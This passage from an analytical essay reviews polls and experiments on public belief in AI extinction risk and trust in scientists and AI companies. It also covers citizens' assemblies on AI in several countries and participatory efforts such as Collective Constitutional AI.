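Jain's headline that voters don't care about the end of humanity goes beyond the poll, which asked voters for their two most important issues. Someone who names rent and health care may still care about AI. Still, thinking that AI will probably end humanity seems to have almost no bearing on whether a voter treats it as a leading political issue. Twenty-seven percent of voters thought extinction likely, and 25 percent thought so but left AI out of their top two issues. The remaining 2 percent or so who included it make up roughly 7 percent of those who expect extinction, compared with 6 percent of all voters who included it, though rounding makes the 7 percent very approximate. Many of those who expect extinction may have been giving a quick answer to a strange question, or they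 may sincerely believe it but see nothing that their vote could do about it.

### Questions that can show a change

To find out whether opinion changed, pollsters need to put the same question to similar samples at different times. Our World in Data, a website that publishes long-run statistics, points out that such data on AI are rare because most surveys are snapshots. Four questions with repeated results are the most useful here:

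| Question | Results |
|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race | 46% (April 2023), 36% (late 2024), 37% (March 2025), 43% (June 2025) |
| AI's effects on society will be negative | 34% (December 2024), 40% (March 2025), 47% (June 2025) |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 37% (2021), 50% (June 2025) |
| AI will do more harm than good in my day-to-day life | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026), 53% (September 2026) |

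The first row comes closest to tracking public belief in existential risk over time, and it does not rise steadily. The late 2024 figure comes from MarketingProfs, and both 2025 figures come from YouGov (2025). Concern about extinction fell by about 10 points after the spring of 2023, even though the extinction statement came out in that period, and had recovered most of that drop by June 2025. The 6-point rise between March and June 2025 is only just larger than chance would produce with samples of about 1,100. If the March 2023 letter alarmed people, the alarm apparently faded within two years.

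General unease about AI has grown more clearly. Most of the increase in the third row, which is from Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), happened between December 2022, when Pew's figure was 38 percent, and August 2023, when it was 52 percent. The pause letter and the extinction statement both came out in those eight months, but ChatGPT also became widely known then, so the polls cannot separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of the product.

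Only the last row covers September 2026. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that the share of Americans who expected AI to do them more harm than good had risen by 11 points in the year to March 2026. After the September warnings, the share was 53 percent, which the pollsters called little changed. The warnings were about human survival and the question is about daily life, so people could have become more afraid of extinction without changing their answer. Still, if the warnings had turned large numbers of people against AI, we would expect some sign of it here.

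YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry in the week of the warnings. Scientists and company leaders may have frightened people, but worry in the United States had already been growing for at least a year, and the same may have been true in Britain. Poll results from just before and just after that week would be the best evidence of whether the warnings had an effect.

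### Too fast, but not for everyone

Most Americans thought AI was developing too fast well before anyone in the industry called for a slowdown in September. In January 2026, 59 percent said so in a Fox News poll, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). YouGov (2026) found 65 percent at the end of May. In late September, it was 64 percent in a probability sample of 2,140 adults, according to Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), for the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. The pollsters used different samples and slightly different answer options, so small differences between their results mean little, but a large jump in September would probably have been visible.

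The overall figure may hide a growing split between the parties. In YouGov's poll, 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. Four months later, Labow's figures were 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. Between the two polls, President Trump had opposed slowing AI down, on the grounds that China would gain an advantage. Some Republicans may have followed his lead while the warnings made some Democrats more worried, so that the two changes roughly cancelled out. Two polls by different organisations can't establish this, but the possibility means that a flat total doesn't prove the warnings had no effect.

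Some people who think AI is moving too fast are worried about things other than extinction. For *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) interviewed a truck driver in rural Minnesota whose main concern was losing his job. He pictured self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night. A pollster might get the same answer from him as from Bengio, though their reasons are entirely different.

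Support for caution is also high when poll questions set it against speed. In May 2025, 77 percent of Americans preferred that companies take their time over AI and avoid mistakes, even if that delayed breakthroughs (Axios, *Americans to business*, 2025). In December 2025, 8 in 10 voters told Fox News that they preferred careful development to racing ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025). In September 2026, 81 percent told Quinnipiac that safety mattered more than staying at the forefront of innovation. The three questions differ too much to show a trend, but large majorities already favored caution before the September warnings.

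How far people want to go in restricting AI depends on the choices a poll gives them. When *Politico*'s poll offered two, 48 percent agreed that AI was "good enough" and that development should pause to reduce the risks, while 31 percent wanted it to continue because of the potential benefits. When the Quinnipiac University Poll offered four, 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Many of the people who chose a pause in *Politico*'s poll would therefore probably settle for a slower pace. A politician who read only that poll might think that almost a majority wanted to halt AI, when more people prefer to slow it down.

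### What experiments have found

Even well-timed polls can only show that opinion changed after a warning. To show that the warning caused the change, researchers need to give it to some people and not others.

YouGov ran a small experiment in its second poll of April 2023, randomly dividing 1,000 people among three versions of a question about a six-month pause on some AI development. Among those asked only whether they supported the pause, 57 percent did. Support was 61 percent among those also told that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter calling for it, and 60 percent among those further told that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened valuable research.

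The difference between 57 and 61 percent could easily be due to chance, because with about 333 people in each group the margin of error on the difference is more than 7 points. So a thousand expert signatures may have had no effect, or a modest one. The critics' objection seems to have made as little difference. The experiment may understate the letter's influence, since the letter had been in the news for weeks and people who saw the plain question may have remembered it.

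A larger study tested the common complaint that extinction warnings distract people from harm AI is already doing, such as discrimination and disinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present harms or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which worried them much more to begin with.

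This is good evidence against one version of the complaint, that each person has a fixed amount of worry and extinction uses it up. A stronger version is that newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time, so a hearing on extinction may take the place of one on biased hiring software even if every voter cares about both. An experiment on individual readers can't test that. The participants also answered soon after reading the headlines, so the results don't show how long the added concern lasted.

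Kestin and Soares studied a much more intensive warning, a public event at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, summarised the book's argument in about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, for example that language models learn from human writing and so may be better placed to understand human values. The audience asked questions at the end.

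Of the about 180 people who attended, 89 completed matching surveys before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power if companies went largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50 to 70 percent.

The median's rise from 50 to 70 percent makes the change look bigger than it was. Respondents chose from seven ranges, and 50 and 70 percent are the midpoints of the ranges 40–60 and 60–80 percent. The median can therefore jump by 20 points when just a few people move up one range. The average rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one, and 6 gave a lower one.

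Newcomers changed their minds the most:

| Had heard or read about the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| At expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Only two of the ten people in the last row changed their answer, but the group is small and its members rated themselves as experts, so the row is not evidence that experts find the argument unconvincing. The groups had started with similar estimates. We would expect the most experienced people to change their estimates least anyway, because they had heard the arguments before. Newcomers would probably have changed theirs after either a good argument or a bad one that they didn't yet know how to answer. Newcomers' confidence in their estimates also rose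 the most, after little more than an hour on a question that specialists have disputed for years.

The event had no control group, such as an audience that took the same survey before and after a talk on something else. Some people may have raised their estimates because they had spent an hour thinking about extinction, or because they wanted to agree with a speaker they had just met. Kestin and Soares calculate that their data are 3,734 times more likely if the event tended to raise estimates than if rises and falls were equally likely. That figure compares only the 29 rises with the 6 falls, so it is fairly strong evidence against luck but doesn't identify the cause. Kestin and Soares did not survey people again later, so the effect may have faded by the following week.

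The audience was also unusual. People had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and their median estimate before the event was 50 percent, compared with 5 percent among AI researchers asked a similar question in 2023. Before Soares spoke, 93 percent of them already agreed with the extinction statement, compared with 70 percent of American voters in July 2023 and about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The study shows that a long, live argument can shift the views of interested people who are new to the subject, at least for an evening. At the 2023 Munk Debate, where the audience heard a full opposing case, agreement that AI poses an existential threat fell slightly.

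### Whether speaking out costs scientists their credibility

Scientists sometimes keep quiet about dangers because they fear people will see them as campaigners. Experiments in other fields suggest this fear is often exaggerated, but that any loss of trust depends on the topic and what the scientist asks for.

Vraga, Myers and colleagues (2018), in *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions*, tested how people judge a scientist who describes a risk without recommending anything. In late 2015, 808 Americans each read part of a newspaper column by a fictional expert, "Dr Dave Wilson", who warned about either flu, severe weather, climate change or marijuana. Readers sometimes guessed Wilson's politics from the topic alone, and those guesses affected how credible they found him. Liberals revised their view of his politics most when he warned about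 marijuana, a danger that conservatives tend to take more seriously. Readers may therefore see a scientist as partisan even when he only describes a risk.

Advocating a policy does not necessarily damage a scientist's credibility further. In *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?*, John Kotcher and colleagues (2017) showed 1,235 Americans social media posts by an invented climate scientist. Some posts only reported a finding, while others called for action. The scientist's credibility fell only when he called for more nuclear power stations, not when he urged people to act on climate change or called for limits on emissions from coal plants. People seem to have objected more to the particular proposal than to a scientist making one.

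Taking a party's side is riskier. The journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. In *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, Floyd Jiuyun Zhang (2023) told a random group of Americans about the endorsement and found that Trump supporters in the group trusted the journal much less and were less interested in its articles about COVID-19. Biden supporters' trust hardly changed.

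If the same pattern holds for AI, a bare warning like the 2023 statement should reduce trust in scientists very little. A call to slow down should not reduce it much more, because most Americans already support slowing down. That could change if slowing AI becomes a Democratic cause. Ratings of AI scientists were almost unrelated to politics in early 2025, but if the party gap on the pace of AI keeps growing, people may start to guess a researcher's politics from a warning about AI, as they guessed Wilson's from a warning about marijuana. These experiments also used scientists with no reputation and no shares in any company, whereas many scientists who warn about AI have a well-known employer.

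A loss of credibility is not always a reason to keep quiet. For Irzik and Kurtulmus, trust in scientists is warranted only if they are fully honest. By that standard, a researcher who believes the danger is grave but sounds relaxed in public to seem neutral deserves less trust than one who speaks openly, even if the public trusts the relaxed researcher more.

### Believing the warning and distrusting the industry

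Many people accept that AI could be catastrophic but distrust the companies whose leaders tell them so. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 73 percent were concerned about human survival and 74 percent had little or no trust in AI company leaders. Since these shares add up to 147 percent, at least 47 percent of Americans must hold both views.

People can distrust a person and still believe some of what that person says. About half of the respondents in *Politico*'s poll thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction genuinely believed it, while 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing. A listener can think that Amodei is sincere about the danger and still doubt that he will put safety before profit. In the terms that Hendriks and colleagues used, that listener credits him with honesty but not with goodwill. The warning may even be more persuasive because of its source, as it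 was in the experiment where the criminal argued for stronger courts. People expect a company to praise its product, so they take notice when it warns of danger instead.

Distrust could also help make the warning believable. Someone who thinks reckless people are building a powerful technology has a reason to fear it, even without an opinion on whether machines might develop their own goals. This explanation fits the finding that more Americans fear what people will do with AI than what AI will do by itself. If it is right, a company that became more trustworthy would make the public less afraid, even if its models were just as hard to control.

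The simplest explanation is that people never relied on the industry's word about the risk. Close to half of Americans were concerned about extinction in April 2023, before the heads of the leading companies signed any warning, and films had for decades shown machines turning on their makers. Landymore writes that the public "is buying what AI leaders are saying", but the leaders may just have started saying what much of the public already thought. In that case the polls show that the public and the industry agree, but offer very little evidence that the industry persuaded anyone.

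An experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could show the same warning to three randomly assigned groups, attributing it to a chief executive in one, a professor in another and an engineer who has just resigned in the third. If the executive was the most persuasive, that would suggest people are impressed by warnings that go against the speaker's own interests. If the source made no difference, people would probably be relying on what they already believed.

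People who accept scientists' warnings about AI have few obvious political leaders to turn to. Only 31 percent of adults approve of how Trump is handling AI, according to Labow. Asked which party would do a better job, 23 percent chose the Democrats, 21 percent chose the Republicans, and 39 percent trusted neither.

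## What citizens' panels on AI have done

A deliberative forum gives people several days to think about an issue, while a poll gives them a few seconds. Organisers usually choose the members by lot, and the members learn about the issue, question experts and debate it before giving a judgement. Since 2023, governments, universities, campaigners and companies have all held such forums on AI, calling them panels, juries or assemblies. The format suits subjects that involve both facts and values, and Americans see AI as such a subject. In the Wisconsin survey, people wanted 57 percent of the debate on AI policy to focus on science and 42 percent on values.

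### An open debate that went wrong

In 2003 the British government had to decide whether farmers could grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially, and it paid for *GM Nation?*, a six-week national debate open to anyone. The debate included more than 600 meetings around the country, and about 37,000 people sent in feedback forms, most of them hostile to GM crops.

Most people who came to the open meetings already cared about the issue. When the debate's independent evaluators surveyed a representative sample soon afterwards, only a little over a third opposed GM food, and about four in ten neither supported nor opposed it. The organisers had also recruited 77 people with no particular involvement in the issue, who met twice in small groups and had two weeks in between to read about it. As they learned more, they became more worried about the risks, but also readier to believe in some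 benefits, such as medical ones. The open meetings had therefore exaggerated a hostility that did exist among the wider public.

The debate also came late. Companies had already developed the crops, and under European law a government needed evidence of harm to refuse one. The government's scientific review came out just after the debate ended, and the results of its farm trials followed that October, so participants could discuss neither. In March 2004 ministers rejected a general ban and approved one GM maize in principle. Many participants had suspected all along that the government had already decided.

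### Choosing members by lot

A lottery reaches people who don't usually go to public meetings. The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union's *A Citizens’ View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024) describes how Belgium recruited 60 people for a panel on AI. The organisers wrote to 16,200 randomly chosen residents and sent half the letters to people in less favourable circumstances, who volunteer less often. About 7 percent signed up. The organisers then drew 60 of these volunteers to fit targets for region, language, age, sex and social background, with extra places for young people. Each member received €320, and parents got free child care. All 60 came to the first weekend, and three dropped out later.

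The draw can correct only for characteristics that the organisers know about. In a questionnaire at the start of the Belgian panel, members rated their agreement that AI has many useful applications at 4.9 out of 5 on average. The average Belgian was unlikely to be so enthusiastic. People who saw no use for AI had probably ignored the invitation letter.

The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) shows this filtering in more detail. The centre, part of a Swiss technical university in Lausanne, wrote to 7,000 people in French-speaking Switzerland. A questionnaire was answered by 734 people, of whom 177 were willing to take part for four days. University graduates made up 44 percent of those who answered and 49 percent of the volunteers. The organisers drew the final 40 members by lot and gave under-represented groups better odds, which reduced the share of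 graduates to 37.5 percent. People on the political right were also less likely to volunteer, and the draw only partly corrected this.

Choosing members by lottery reduces self-selection but doesn't remove it. These forums are also too small to work as polls. Even if 40 members were a random sample, the margin of error on a vote would be about 15 points. The forums are better evidence of which arguments and proposals people with very different backgrounds can accept after studying an issue.

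### Who sets the question

Whoever commissions a forum usually chooses what it discusses, and can leave out awkward topics. Meta, which owns Facebook, has commissioned several forums from Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. The lab uses Deliberative Polling, in which a large sample answers a questionnaire, reads briefing papers, talks in small groups, questions experts and then answers the questionnaire again. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2024]* (2024) covers 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, who discussed the principles AI chatbots should follow with users.

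In November 2025 Meta joined Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash in a forum of 503 people in the United States and India on AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, the guiding questions were how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants preferred agents for low-risk tasks but were open to medical and financial uses with safeguards, such as the user's approval before an agent completes an action.

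A company can use such answers when designing a product. But the guiding questions assume that companies will build agents, so the answers don't show that the public consents to their building them.

Public bodies can set narrow questions too. In Snohomish County, north of Seattle, an assembly met over three weekends in spring 2026 to advise the county on its own use of AI. Jessica Rhodes, a member who worried about the environmental harm from data centres, said the facilitators kept steering the group back to the subject. The facilitators replied that they had limited time and had to focus on what the county controls. Rhodes and a few others wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and the facilitators eventually agreed to print them as an appendix, according to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026).

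Belgium gave its panel members more freedom. The foreign ministry chose AI as the theme, but the organisers began with what members thought and felt about it, and let them pick the topics. The disadvantage was that, as Missions Publiques' *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence* notes, members produced a general vision instead of recommendations, and it is harder to check whether a government has followed a vision.

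Connected by Data, an independent campaign group, organised Britain's People's Panel on AI. Twelve people, chosen by lot, spent a week in autumn 2023 following the AI Fringe, a series of public events around the government's AI summit at Bletchley Park. According to Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI* (2023), they made recommendations to government, industry, civil society and academia. The panel also judged how well the summit and the Fringe had represented the public's concerns, a question the events' organisers might not have thought to ask. But the government had not commissioned the panel and was not obliged to respond to it.

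These are the main forums on AI so far:

| Forum | Members | Time | Commissioner or organiser | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 12 | One week, 2023 | Connected by Data | Recommendations and a review of the summit |
| Brazil, Germany, Spain, US | 1,545 | October 2023 | Meta | Opinions before and after |
| Belgium | 60 | Three weekends, 2024 | Foreign ministry | 9 key messages |
| Ireland, on health care | 24 | September to December 2024 | IPPOSI, a platform of patient groups, scientists and industry | 25 recommendations |
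| US, on a Colorado AI law | 254 | October 2025 | Stanford | Opinions compared with control groups |
| French-speaking Switzerland | 40 | Four days, 2025 | EPFL AI Center | 20 proposals |
| US and India, on AI agents | 503 | November 2025 | Six companies, with Stanford | Opinions after deliberation |
| Snohomish County, US | 29 | Three weekends, 2026 | County council | 35 recommendations |

The Irish jury wanted strong regulation and believed that AI in health care should always work alongside people, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025).

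### Who picks the experts

Members of a citizens' panel face the same problem as anyone else who has to rely on experts, except that someone has chosen the experts for them. At the Swiss assembly, the main speaker on the first day was Marcel Salathé, a professor at the centre that organised and partly funded it, and he spoke again on the second day. The members later proposed lasting public funding for AI research and named the organisers' own university as an example of where it could go.

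That doesn't prove anyone steered them. In the survey before the assembly, 57 percent of respondents already highly trusted universities and research institutes to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10 percent for technology companies. Members also rated the university team's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. But members can notice a pushy speaker much more easily than an argument nobody mentioned. In the same survey, 63 percent were very worried that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable, and 59 percent were very worried about job losses. Jobs became one of the assembly's five main issues and loss of control did not, although the preamble to the proposals asks for limits on AI's power to make decisions by itself. The members may simply have found jobs easier to write proposals about. An outsider can't tell whether that was the reason without knowing what the experts said about each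 danger.

Organisers can limit this influence in several ways. In Belgium, experts answered the members' questions instead of opening with a lecture, a committee oversaw the process, and another group of experts criticised the draft on the last weekend. For the 2025 forum on AI agents, academics and nonprofits checked the briefing papers for balance.

Snohomish County kept its staff away from its citizens' assembly to protect the assembly's independence. Members heard from law professors, AI company leaders and a former prime minister of Norway, but not from the people who would have to carry out their recommendations. Several members objected. Nate Nehring, a councillor who had sponsored the assembly, had wanted the county's IT staff to attend. Excluding people with an interest in the result can also exclude those who know most about the subject. It might have been better to let the staff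 speak and disclose their interest.

Balance would be harder to achieve in a forum on the risk of human extinction from AI. Inviting equal numbers of alarmed and unalarmed researchers could create the false balance that Koehler studied, and surveys of researchers don't settle the right proportion. Organizers could let members call witnesses themselves once they know what the dispute is about.

### How members reach a judgement

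Members normally work in small groups with a facilitator, write proposals, comment on one another's drafts and then vote. In Snohomish, one group proposed that the county stop using any AI system with an error rate above 15 percent, while others thought 5 percent more appropriate. An expert can estimate how often a system fails, but how many failures a county should tolerate is partly a question of values, which the members were as entitled to answer as anyone.

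The Snohomish assembly passed a recommendation only if at least 80 percent voted for it. With 29 voters, that means 24 votes, so six opponents could block any recommendation. A recommendation that the county use AI to help employees, not to replace whole departments, got 79 percent, which would be 23 votes. (New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* puts the membership at 40, but no vote among 40 people can come out at 79 percent.) Such a high threshold makes it difficult to dismiss the approved recommendations as the work of one faction. The final report also listed several dozen recommendations that failed with between 50 and 80 percent of the vote.

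The 35 proposals that passed include telling residents when they are dealing with AI, having humans make all final decisions, and setting up an oversight board of independent experts, residents and county employees.

Agreement can also hide doubts. The Belgian panel approved all nine of its messages almost unanimously, but one member abstained because he felt he had hardly been able to take part in the debate, and others said they knew too little about economics to support the message on that subject.

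### What changed in members' minds

The Belgian organisers gave members the same questionnaire at the start and end of the panel. These are average scores out of 5, where 5 means full agreement or complete trust:

| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| I trust artificial intelligence | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| The development of AI worries me | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| AI is a threat to employment | 2.9 | 1.5 |
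| Trust in politics in general | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Trust in the Belgian government | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Trust in the European institutions | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Citizens chosen by lot can develop a vision on complex issues | 3.8 | 4.4 |

Members came to trust AI much more, but not the institutions that regulate it. In a speech that Kurzy.cz reprinted, Dubravka Šuica, then a vice-president of the European Commission, told the members she hoped citizens would now trust politicians and institutions more, but the members' trust scores give little support for that hope.

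The fall in members' worry about jobs is odd, because they warned in their own report of unemployment, lower pay and the loss of creative professions. Perhaps they had come to think that governments could manage these dangers, and wrote the report to make sure governments did. If so, their lower worry scores don't mean they wanted less regulation.

Like the one-evening event at Harvard, the panel had no control group. With one, researchers could have calculated:

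effect of the forum = (members' score after − before) − (control group's score after − before)

Trust in AI rose by 1.2 points among the Belgian members. If it had risen by 0.3 points among similar people who did not take part, perhaps because they had started using a chatbot, the panel's effect would have been 0.9 points.

Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a forum on the Colorado law with 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, and control groups of 273 and 67 people respectively. The participants discussed software that makes decisions about jobs, housing and health care.

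Other forums also made people more positive about AI. The Swiss members reported a significantly more favourable view at the end, in the statistical sense. In Meta's 2023 forum, the share of American participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose from just under half to over half, according to *Meta study says it hosted special event that shifted opinion on AI*. A university AI centre and an AI company would both presumably welcome such results, which is a reason to want independent evaluation. National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly* says an outside organisation would evaluate the Snohomish process.

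No forum on AI seems to have published a before-and-after measure of trust in AI researchers. The Belgian questionnaire asked about AI and about politicians. The Swiss one came closest, since it asked about universities and research institutes, but the centre published answers only from before the assembly. The centre could easily have asked again afterwards, when members had spent four days listening to some of these researchers.

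Members stop being typical of the public as they learn, which is a broader objection to all these results. This change is intended, because a forum is supposed to indicate what people might think if they had time to study the issue. It becomes a problem when a politician presents the forum's conclusions as what the public thinks now, or expects everyone else to adopt them. The Belgian members noticed the gap between themselves and the public. They complained that the country's media had shown little interest in the panel, and asked for a large public information effort on AI.

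### What happened to the recommendations

The body that commissions a forum can ignore its recommendations, even if the forum was excellent. Under the OECD's principles for such forums, which DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide* draws on, public authorities should commit in advance to acting on the recommendations or responding to them. An authority may have good reasons to reject a proposal, but it should explain them.

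Responses to citizens' forums on other subjects have varied widely. An Irish citizens' assembly recommended in 2017 that the country legalise abortion, and voters agreed in a referendum the next year. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a citizens' convention on climate "without a filter", then rejected or weakened many of them. The convention's members later rated the government's response at about 3 out of 10 on average.

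The record on AI is thin so far. Snohomish councillors, who had said they would consider making the assembly's recommendations law, received its report in July 2026. *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI* (Richmond, 2026) describes the council recognising the work, which is a much smaller step than adopting it. The assembly's members had their own reasons for doubt. On the first weekend they saw a list of AI tools the county already used, including one that helps 911 operators decide what to ask callers. "Why are we here if they're already using this," one asked, with an expletive.

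Belgium's panel met just after the EU had finished negotiating the AI Act, its main law on AI. The members turned out to be concerned about deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) and AI's effect on the environment, which EU policy did not sufficiently address, according to a statement published by Press Club. They could have influenced the law if they had met a year earlier. Their messages might still affect how the EU applies or amends it, but this is much the same mistake as in *GM Nation?*

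In Britain, the People's Panel got more attention than action. Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (2023) reports that the deputy head of the industry group techUK said "we haven't heard enough from the people". Two members later spoke at a techUK conference, and the panel later helped guide the Public Voices in AI research project. An employee involved in Meta's forums told Democracy Technologies that "the commitment is very real", but that the company was still working out how best to use the results. Without a published list of what Meta changed and what it rejected, outsiders have to take the employee's word about that commitment.

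### Could an assembly help slow AI down?

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, propose a global citizens' assembly, independent of governments and AI companies, to judge the pace of the most advanced AI. Landemore and Tang argue that companies and countries race because they don't trust one another to slow down.

Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 4 to each of two rivals, racing is worth 2 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth 0. If a company thinks its rival will slow down with probability p, slowing down is worth 4p on average. It should slow down if 4p is more than 2, i.e. if p is above one half. A credible assurance that raised p from 40 to 60 percent would change its decision without anyone forcing it.

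The argument depends on those values. If racing ahead of a rival who had slowed down were worth 5, each company would do better to race no matter what it expected the other to do, and assurance alone would not help. Landemore and Tang think a shared slowdown is worth more than a temporary lead, because the lead could end in disaster for everyone. Company leaders who think disaster is unlikely may disagree.

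Landemore and Tang also argue that evaluators who are brought in by the companies, and who judge them against the companies' own limits, cannot reassure a rival government. An assembly would be more independent, but its members would need evaluators to inspect models and data centres for them. It seems better suited to deciding how much risk is acceptable than to checking whether a company has kept its word. Its members would also have to persuade the US and Chinese governments to listen.

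No citizens' panel on AI has been held on this scale yet. The coalition behind the idea began with an assembly of nearly 70 students around the Paris AI summit, according to Democracy Without Borders. In June 2026, an Irish parliamentary committee recommended a national citizens' assembly on AI, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

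### When more distrust is a good result

If the aim is warranted trust, a good forum will lower members' trust in those who don't deserve it. Organisers often hope that a forum will build trust, however, and may count it as a failure if members leave more suspicious than they came.

Suppose that panel members at first trust two AI companies equally, at 50 on a scale of 100. They then learn that one publishes its failed safety tests and the other hides them. Their trust in the first rises to 60, and their trust in the second falls to 20. Average trust has dropped to 40, but the members are now better at telling whom to believe. An evaluator who asked only about "AI companies" would record only a loss of trust. The same could happen with AI researchers, some of whom have better records and fewer conflicts of interest than others.

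For the same reason, the Belgian members' higher trust in AI is not in itself a success. With a better questionnaire, evaluators could ask members what they trust particular systems and researchers to do, following O'Neill's question "To do what?", and compare the answers with evidence of how reliable each one is.

Taking part in a panel can also lead distrustful people to make demands that officials can act on, even if their distrust remains. Hillary Moralez joined the Snohomish assembly hoping to stop the county from using AI at all. By the third weekend, she could see that it might help with translation, and she better understood why other members used it. She was still deeply concerned about AI and frustrated that officials had adopted so much of it without asking residents. But she now wanted transparency and accountability, and the assembly's recommendations described how the county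 could provide them.

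## What changes when the public takes part in AI research

In participatory research, people outside the profession help choose the research questions, methods, data or standards, whereas citizens' panels usually advise on AI that other people have already built. Participatory research could make AI researchers more trustworthy as well as more trusted, but much depends on what the participants can change.

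### From being informed to holding a veto

The usual yardstick comes from American city planning. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, arranged public participation on eight rungs according to how much power citizens have. Recent AI projects fit on it roughly like this:

| Rung | What citizens can do | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2. Manipulation, therapy | Nothing, since the organisers only want to win them over | An advisory board that exists for publicity |
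| 3. Informing | Learn what others have decided | Anthropic publishes the principles it trains its Claude models on |
| 4. Consultation | Give views that nobody has to follow | Anthropic asks its users what they want from AI |
| 5. Placation | Advise, while others keep the right to decide | Americans vote on rules for an experimental model |
| 6. Partnership | Negotiate and share decisions | Disabled people veto categories in a Microsoft safety test |
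| 7. Delegated power | Hold most of the seats where decisions are made | No clear example |
| 8. Citizen control | Run the project | Māori speakers collect and control their own language data |

These placings are rough, because people often have a lot of power over one decision and none over another. Disabled people who can veto a category in a test have no say in whether a company releases a model that fails the test. Arnstein called participation without a redistribution of power "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless", because it lets the powerful claim that they considered every side.

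*Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) describes how Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and labelled 300 hours of speech over ten days in 2018, enough to build speech recognition. The community kept control of the data by refusing to let companies have it. It insisted that Māori people should build any technology based on the recordings and be the main beneficiaries.

Members of Masakhane, a network of more than 400 people working on African languages, also run it themselves. They voted on meeting agendas, moved freely between roles and produced 46 translation benchmarks (standard tests) covering 39 African languages. But running a project doesn't guarantee control over how others use its results, and companies could use Masakhane's to improve their own products and give nothing back. The Māori kept that control by not sharing their data.

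### A thousand Americans write rules for a chatbot

Collective Constitutional AI is the best-documented attempt to let the public shape a language model. It builds on Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method for training a model to follow written principles. A grader model compares two possible answers against a principle, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", and picks the one that fits better. Training then makes the main model more likely to give that kind of answer.

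Anthropic's employees had chosen the original principles. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public input into AI, asked about 1,000 Americans to write an alternative set. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the results.

The 1,002 participants resembled the adult population in age, gender, income and region. The organisers could not balance the sample by race because the survey company's tools did not track it. They also screened out people who had not read about or discussed generative AI, since participants in earlier trials had been confused and made off-topic suggestions. The screening was practical, but it excluded people whom the model's behaviour could also affect. About four in ten Americans had not heard of ChatGPT that spring.

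On a website called Polis, participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's statements, and after 30 votes they could add their own. The organisers supplied 21 statements to start with, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing principles. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The Collective Intelligence Project then narrowed the statements to 275 by removing those that were duplicates, nonsense, hateful or irrelevant, or that asked for something this kind of training could not deliver, such as "The AI should report illegal activity".

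Software then sorted the participants by how they had voted and found two groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. It gave each statement a score for "group-aware consensus":

score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

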